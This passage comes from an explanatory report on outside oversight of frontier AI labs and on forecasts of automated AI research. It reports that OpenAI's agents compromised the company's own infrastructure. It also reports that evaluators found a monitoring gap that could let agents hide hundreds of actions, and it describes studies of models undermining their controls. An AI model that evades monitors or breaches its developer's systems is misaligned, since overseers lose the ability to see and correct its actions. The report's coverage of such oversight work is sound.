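Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive or work against their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also points out that some risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, for example on whether its monitors cover everything the model does.

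Three kinds of outside check now exist, and they differ in how far they reach into a company's research.

| Outside check | Does it cover research before release? | Who could order a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, as far as the company's agreement allows | The company |
| White House accord | Yes, it covers training as well as deployment | The company, including a committee of its board |
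| EU AI Act | Mostly not | The European Commission, for models on the market |

Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can see some of what its staff see. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. More evaluators would make keeping up easier, but they would still need the company to act on what they found.

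OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in November. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

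The terms limit what the public will learn. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz considers the four groups good choices but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. His objection seems fair, because evaluators with limited access can examine only what the company has agreed to let them see.

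In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that the company had missed. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they hadn't verified this.

The White House accord also covers work inside companies. Leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the one-page document on September 29. It commits the companies to monitor their models during training and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Under the accord, an internal team and then an outside auditor check the controls, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure problems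 are fixed.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the January date. A committee could stop a training run that managers wanted to continue. But its members belong to the company's own board, and the accord gives the government no way to overrule them if they do nothing.

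The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model on the European market, but it largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore act against a model that customers already use, but probably not against GPT-6.1 Astra while OpenAI kept it internal. The threat of losing European sales might still make a company more careful in its research.

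In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents, so it could learn much about internal research without the companies' consent. Those powers would not let it halt a training run, and an investigation is slow compared with an AI agent. Members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, mentioned in *OpenAI tightens controls its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), but it was still a proposal in August.

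### Whether competition leaves companies free to stop

A company may have full power to stop its research but feel unable to do so because its rivals would carry on. Anthropic argues that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who leads. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification is the hard part, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Companies would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

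OpenAI's leaders face similar pressure. In August, Pachocki spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Kahn quotes him as saying that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defences. On that view, a company that stops loses its lead and leaves others less protected. But any company could make the same argument, including the one whose model the others need protection from.

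The 2026 pauses show that a company can stop work despite competition. OpenAI halted important work twice in three months, with no agreement from its rivals, and says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also gave up a planned release.

But the pauses were short, and OpenAI had reasons other than restraint to stop. Its agents had compromised its own infrastructure, and a company that can't secure its systems risks losing customers and secrets. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, also quoted by Global Security Mag, calls rogue models "an actual business risk". A company might be much less willing to stop over a danger that fell mainly on other people or would take years to appear.

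The pauses also caused only a small setback. At the Epoch index's public trend of 14 points a year, a company that made no progress for two weeks would fall about half a point behind. OpenAI probably lost less in August, when it moved most of the chips to other models. A company that stopped completely for six months would fall 7 points behind, or 14 if its rivals were moving at twice the usual pace. No leading company has yet paused for that long while its competitors continued.

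## Interviews, surveys and forecasts

The setback from a six-month pause depends on how fast a company's research would otherwise have gone. Nobody can measure that in advance, but researchers can guess. Several organisations have asked them what AI does for them now, what would happen if it did all of the research, and when that might happen. Many of the respondents work for the companies whose progress they were judging.

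### Expectations before coding agents

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of Epoch AI about how much of their work AI might take over within five years. Two expected agents that could write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which might automate half or more of their daily work. Two expected better coding assistants with a modest effect on research, and the other four expected something in between. One called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. All eight thought that automation would focus on coding and debugging, and that people would still form hypotheses and analyse results.

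Two years later, the forecasts by Owen's interviewees look right about the order and mostly too cautious about the speed. Agents at Anthropic already write most of the code, so the two optimists were closest. Of the obstacles the interviewees listed, agents can now cope with long and complicated codebases, but trouble with open-ended planning still caused agents to fail on the unpublished NeurIPS questions.

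In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine a more extreme case, in which 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company and each copy thought 30 times faster. This would give the company 900 times as much labour. The supply of chips for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips. The last column below is derived from their answers.

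| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Time needed for normal progress | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 to 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5, rising to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in 0.3 years; 10 in 3 to 4 | 10, falling to about 3 |
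| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1 year; 10 in 1 to 2 | 3, rising to between 5 and 10 |

Forethought summarises this as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. Even a 20-fold speed-up is small compared with a 900-fold increase in labour. If every doubling of labour raised the pace by the same percentage, that percentage would be about 7% for an overall speed-up of 2 times and 36% for one of 20 times.

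Most of the five attributed the gap to the time experiments take to run on a limited number of chips. One said jobs were already queuing. They disagreed much more about how far clever researchers could get around this limit. Estimates of the gain from never having a bug ranged from 5% to fivefold, and estimates of the gain from running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from 5% to tenfold. Small experiments would benefit most, because people spend longer coding them than running them. But some techniques work only in large models. For example, training on human ratings of a model's answers helped GPT-3 but might have done nothing for GPT-2.

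They also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress in under four months, then the next seven years' worth in about three years. One interviewee (Forethought doesn't say which) said that a company would use up the easy improvements and then need more chips. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over time. That fits the view of another interviewee, who thought a breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer (the network design behind today's leading models) was likely within ten years and that abundant labour would find it sooner.

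The lowest of these estimates may already be out of date. Researcher 1 thought full automation would make the first few years of progress 1.5 times faster. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice the earlier pace, with people still directing the work. The low end of METR's range is 1.3, so both figures could be right, but it would be odd if full automation added less than partial automation has.

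Forethought interviewed only five people, too few for firm conclusions, and found them through its own professional contacts, who tend to expect fast progress. The interviewer also read out a list of possible ways around the shortage of chips, which may have raised some estimates. One interviewee doubted the premise, expecting real AI systems to be much better than people at some research tasks and worse at others.

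### What staff delegate and how much they gain

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in 59% of their daily work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They delegated tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring, while keeping strategy and any design decisions that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation. Many expected this division to change, and the share of the staff's Claude Code use that went to designing and planning code had already risen from 1% in February to about 10% in August.

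One engineer said the feedback loop of building something, scheduling meetings about it and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but could now take a couple of hours with colleagues in the room. Much of that saving probably comes from less waiting between meetings, which measures of code output would not capture.

Some staff worried that they were losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would recognise as a problem. If people gain that experience by doing the work by hand for years, a company that delegates the work may later have fewer people able to judge it.

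On average, the staff thought Claude made them 50% more productive, compared with 20% a year earlier. The number of code changes each engineer merged per day had risen by 67% when the company adopted Claude Code, which gives the claim some support. But the responses weren't anonymous, keen users were more likely to reply, and people had to remember how they had worked a year before.

The later poll, in March 2026, produced a much larger number. The median estimate among 130 people from Anthropic's research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded dashboards and other extras. Anthropic thinks the true gain was "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought through the possible biases, but still finds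 it plausible that much of its technical staff does its core work several times faster.

METR's research supports a bigger discount. In its early-2025 trial of 16 developers and 246 tasks (Fortune, 2025), AI slowed people down, and participants overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026). Producing four times as much means each piece of work takes 75% less time. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same 40 points, the real saving would be 35%, and output would be about 1.5 times as high. The same correction would turn the 50% gain of August 2025 into a small loss. Nothing shows that the error stays the same size as tools improve, so these figures illustrate how far off the staff's reports could be and aren't better estimates.

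METR has also surveyed technical workers elsewhere. According to Angels Den, an investment site, 349 people took part, about 2% of those METR emailed. The site reports that the median respondent claimed to work three times faster with AI, but that the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times when METR asked about the value of the work.

People could honestly report both a large increase in the number of tasks they complete with AI and a much smaller increase in the value of their work. Suppose an engineer used to finish ten tasks a month, each worth $1,000 to her company. With AI, she finishes the same ten and adds 20 small ones worth $200 each. She completes three times as many tasks, but their total value rises from $10,000 to $14,000, or 1.4 times. Windfall Trust's *Mismeasuring productivity and agents* describes a similar argument from METR, that people use AI most for things that weren't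 worth doing before. In 2025, Anthropic's staff said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude.

METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR suspects they had its earlier findings in mind, which may have made their answers more accurate or just more cautious. An early look at respondents' public output suggested to METR that the largest claimed gains were exaggerated.

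The trials err in the opposite direction. METR's second trial probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, so its estimate is likely too low. The estimates range widely, from a trial that couldn't rule out zero effect to a poll that found a factor of four. Staff polls are good evidence of what people delegate to AI, which they see every day, but much weaker evidence of how much they would get done without it.

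### Whether AI can learn to choose problems

How long people keep the decisions that need taste depends on what kind of skill taste is.

Anthropic suggests that AI systems may eventually acquire taste, just as they learned to explain why a joke is funny or work out what another person believes. It cites rising scores on its next-step test as an early sign. But companies have far fewer examples for training taste, because a research direction may take a year to prove good or bad, whereas a reader can tell within seconds whether someone has explained a joke correctly. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

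Agents may produce some of the missing examples, because every experiment they run leaves a record of what they tried and what happened. Those records could train the kind of model Chen and colleagues proposed for predicting whether an experiment will succeed, but they would contain less information about whether a project was worth starting.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI might not need much research taste. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but that most progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks, which rarely requires such ideas. Much other research varies known experiments, and he thinks AI systems can choose those variations too. He concludes that an uncreative system could improve itself, though more slowly than one with original ideas.

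Clark acknowledges that he found little evidence of originality in AI systems. Mathematicians tried a Google model on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, got 13 solutions, and judged one of them mildly interesting. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a Go move that astonished experts. Ten years later, nothing more impressive had replaced it as the standard example of originality, which Clark considers a weakly discouraging sign. AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems since he wrote, which weakens his point. But people had already decided that those problems mattered, and mathematicians can check a proof far more reliably than a research plan.

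Research taste, the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, may instead depend on something that today's methods can't produce. Anthropic describes a possible future in which more data and computing power never give AI this judgement. Further progress would then require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, and nobody could use trend lines to predict when it would come.

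Anthropic considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. Those curves are a good reason to expect further gains in coding, but they are least informative about taste, which is one of the hardest abilities to measure. Anthropic's better argument is that even if AI never acquires taste, people could leave nearly everything else to it and spend their time choosing projects. If choosing takes up 5% of a researcher's week, she could direct up to 20 times as many projects with agents doing the rest, provided she had enough chips. However, her twentieth idea would probably be worse than her first, and she would still have to wait for each project's experiments to run. Agents might also help her find the missing idea sooner, an effect one of Forethought's interviewees expected from abundant labour.

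How much this matters depends on how much better the best choices of experiment are than ordinary ones, and those interviewees also disagreed about that. One thought competent researchers already choose experiments almost as well as anybody could, because noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from past experiments. Another thought a few experiments are worth vastly more than the rest. If one experiment in a hundred produced half the progress, someone who could recognise it in advance would get that half using 1% of the chips. On the first view, AI with excellent taste would not speed up research much, and people's advantage in taste would not delay automation much. On the second, whoever has the best taste largely determines the pace of research.

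### Keeping people in the loop by design

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta's AI research laboratory, FAIR, think companies should build AI that is good at doing research with people, rather than pursue their current goal of AI that improves itself alone. The collaboration would range from identifying problems to designing experiments and analysing errors. Models became good at coding because companies worked on it, and Weston and Foerster expect the same of collaboration if companies create benchmarks and training data for it.

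They claim this would be faster as well as safer. People and AI are good at different things, and researchers took many wrong turns before earlier breakthroughs, so a joint team should find the next one sooner than an AI system that can't yet work alone. People who take part in every step can also redirect the work. An autonomous system with the goal of "solving AI" might pursue a version of that goal that leaves out what people need.

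This position paper has no experiments to support its claim about speed. The tests described earlier gave mixed results. Loose human directions helped one group of Anthropic's agents, but specific human ideas gave another group no advantage. Weston and Foerster also expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, which would shrink the advantage they describe.

An invented project shows how human involvement could go from saving time to costing it. An agent needs seven days and has to make five choices in a row, and one bad choice ruins the result. A researcher can check each choice, but the project then takes nine and a half days because the agent has to wait for her. A team that starts again after each failure would need these average times to get a good result:

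| Chance that each choice is good | Agent alone | With the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 80% alone, 95% with her | 21 days | 12 days |
| 95% alone, 97% with her | 9 days | 11 days |

In the second row, the researcher still improves every choice but slows the project down. The example also assumes that the team can recognise a ruined result. If it can't, the agent working alone in the second row produces faulty findings 23% of the time, compared with 14% when she checks, and other work may build on them before anyone notices.

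Some safety researchers would keep people involved even if that slows the work. They are most concerned about exploratory work, in which agents follow many branching lines of research with no fixed endpoint. An early mistake can undermine all the work that builds on it, and a person who sees only the final report can't tell which branches the agents abandoned or why. These researchers want tools that show people the important decisions while there is still time to change them. They suspect that safety research involves more of this exploration than capability research. If so, a company that removed people from the loop would speed up capability work more than safety work.

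One objection is that agents with good taste and honest reports wouldn't need such close guidance, and that a laboratory that did without it would pull ahead. Defenders of close guidance answer that nobody would leave even an excellent human researcher unchecked for a year. Small errors can also build up across generations of models. Clark calculates that a method for keeping AI systems aligned that works 99.9% of the time per generation would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. If people caught and corrected half of the errors in each generation, accuracy after 500 generations would be about 78%. The calculation assumes that nothing else ever corrects an error, so it shows how errors can compound more than it predicts what will happen.

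Pachocki also wants people to remain part of the process, and calls this a harder problem than automating the research. He says OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A company that believes this will find it hard to keep a human step that takes two days out of every eleven, unless its rivals do the same.

### Forecast dates and the events they describe

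Forecasts of automated research are easy to misread because "automated research" can mean an agent that completes an assigned project or a system that runs the whole research programme.

| Source | Event | Date | Must AI choose the problems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Target of March 2028 | OpenAI doesn't say |
| Clark | A system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | At least 60% likely by the end of 2028 | Yes, although routine choices might be enough |
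| Pachocki | Progress continues at its present speed into recursive self-improvement | None given | To a growing extent |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 model | Full automation of coding | Three to five years later than in *AI 2027* | No |
| Survey of AI researchers, cited by Owen | AI can do all of an AI researcher's tasks | Over half gave it at least a 50% chance by 2044 | Yes |

OpenAI's 2028 date is a goal, which Altman announced in October 2025. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took it to mean an AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously. People could still choose the projects for such a system. OpenAI met its earlier goal of a research intern on time, but only by its own definition and measurements.

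Clark's forecast is the most demanding of the early ones because it leaves no role for people. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he also gives the same event a 30% chance by 2027. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his forecasts imply that a system that hasn't arrived by then has a 43% chance of arriving during 2028. He also expects that a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two of May 2026, at least among models well short of the frontier.

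His evidence is mostly about execution. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small models to do well on particular tests, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for versions trained by the models' developers. People choose the goal in both benchmarks, so even near-perfect scores wouldn't show that AI could run a research programme. The results support his forecast only if he is right that running a programme takes little originality.

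The forecast is also about capability, so a system that could build its successor might exist in 2028 at a company where people still choose every project. This may explain how Clark's 60% is compatible with the milder expectation in *When AI builds itself*, where Anthropic says the evidence suggests a future in which AI does much of the development while people set directions and judge results. Alternatively, people might have that role for only a couple of years.

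The AI Futures Project's date is for coding alone, so people could still be choosing every experiment when it arrives.

The survey in the last row is the oldest forecast and predicts the slowest progress. Its respondents were predicting when machines would reach human-level intelligence in general, which by definition includes the ability to do AI research. Individual answers ranged from a few years to centuries, and the typical date changed with the wording of the question, so Owen doesn't consider the forecasts robust. The respondents also answered before agents could do much research work. The eight people Owen interviewed in 2024 mostly underestimated AI's progress in coding over the next two years, and the survey's respondents may have made the same mistake. But if the hard part of research is choosing problems, rapid progress in coding doesn't mean equally rapid progress on that part.

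Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that the systems of the next few years will bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones, based on internal results that outsiders can't examine. He may know more than any outside forecaster about what OpenAI's next models can do. He also helps lead a company that needs investors to believe in those models, though he argues in the same essay that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

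He also expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. If he is right, several of the dates in the table could slip without any technical problem. OpenAI's March 2028 target could be one of them, since OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough, and it has already paused some training for that reason.
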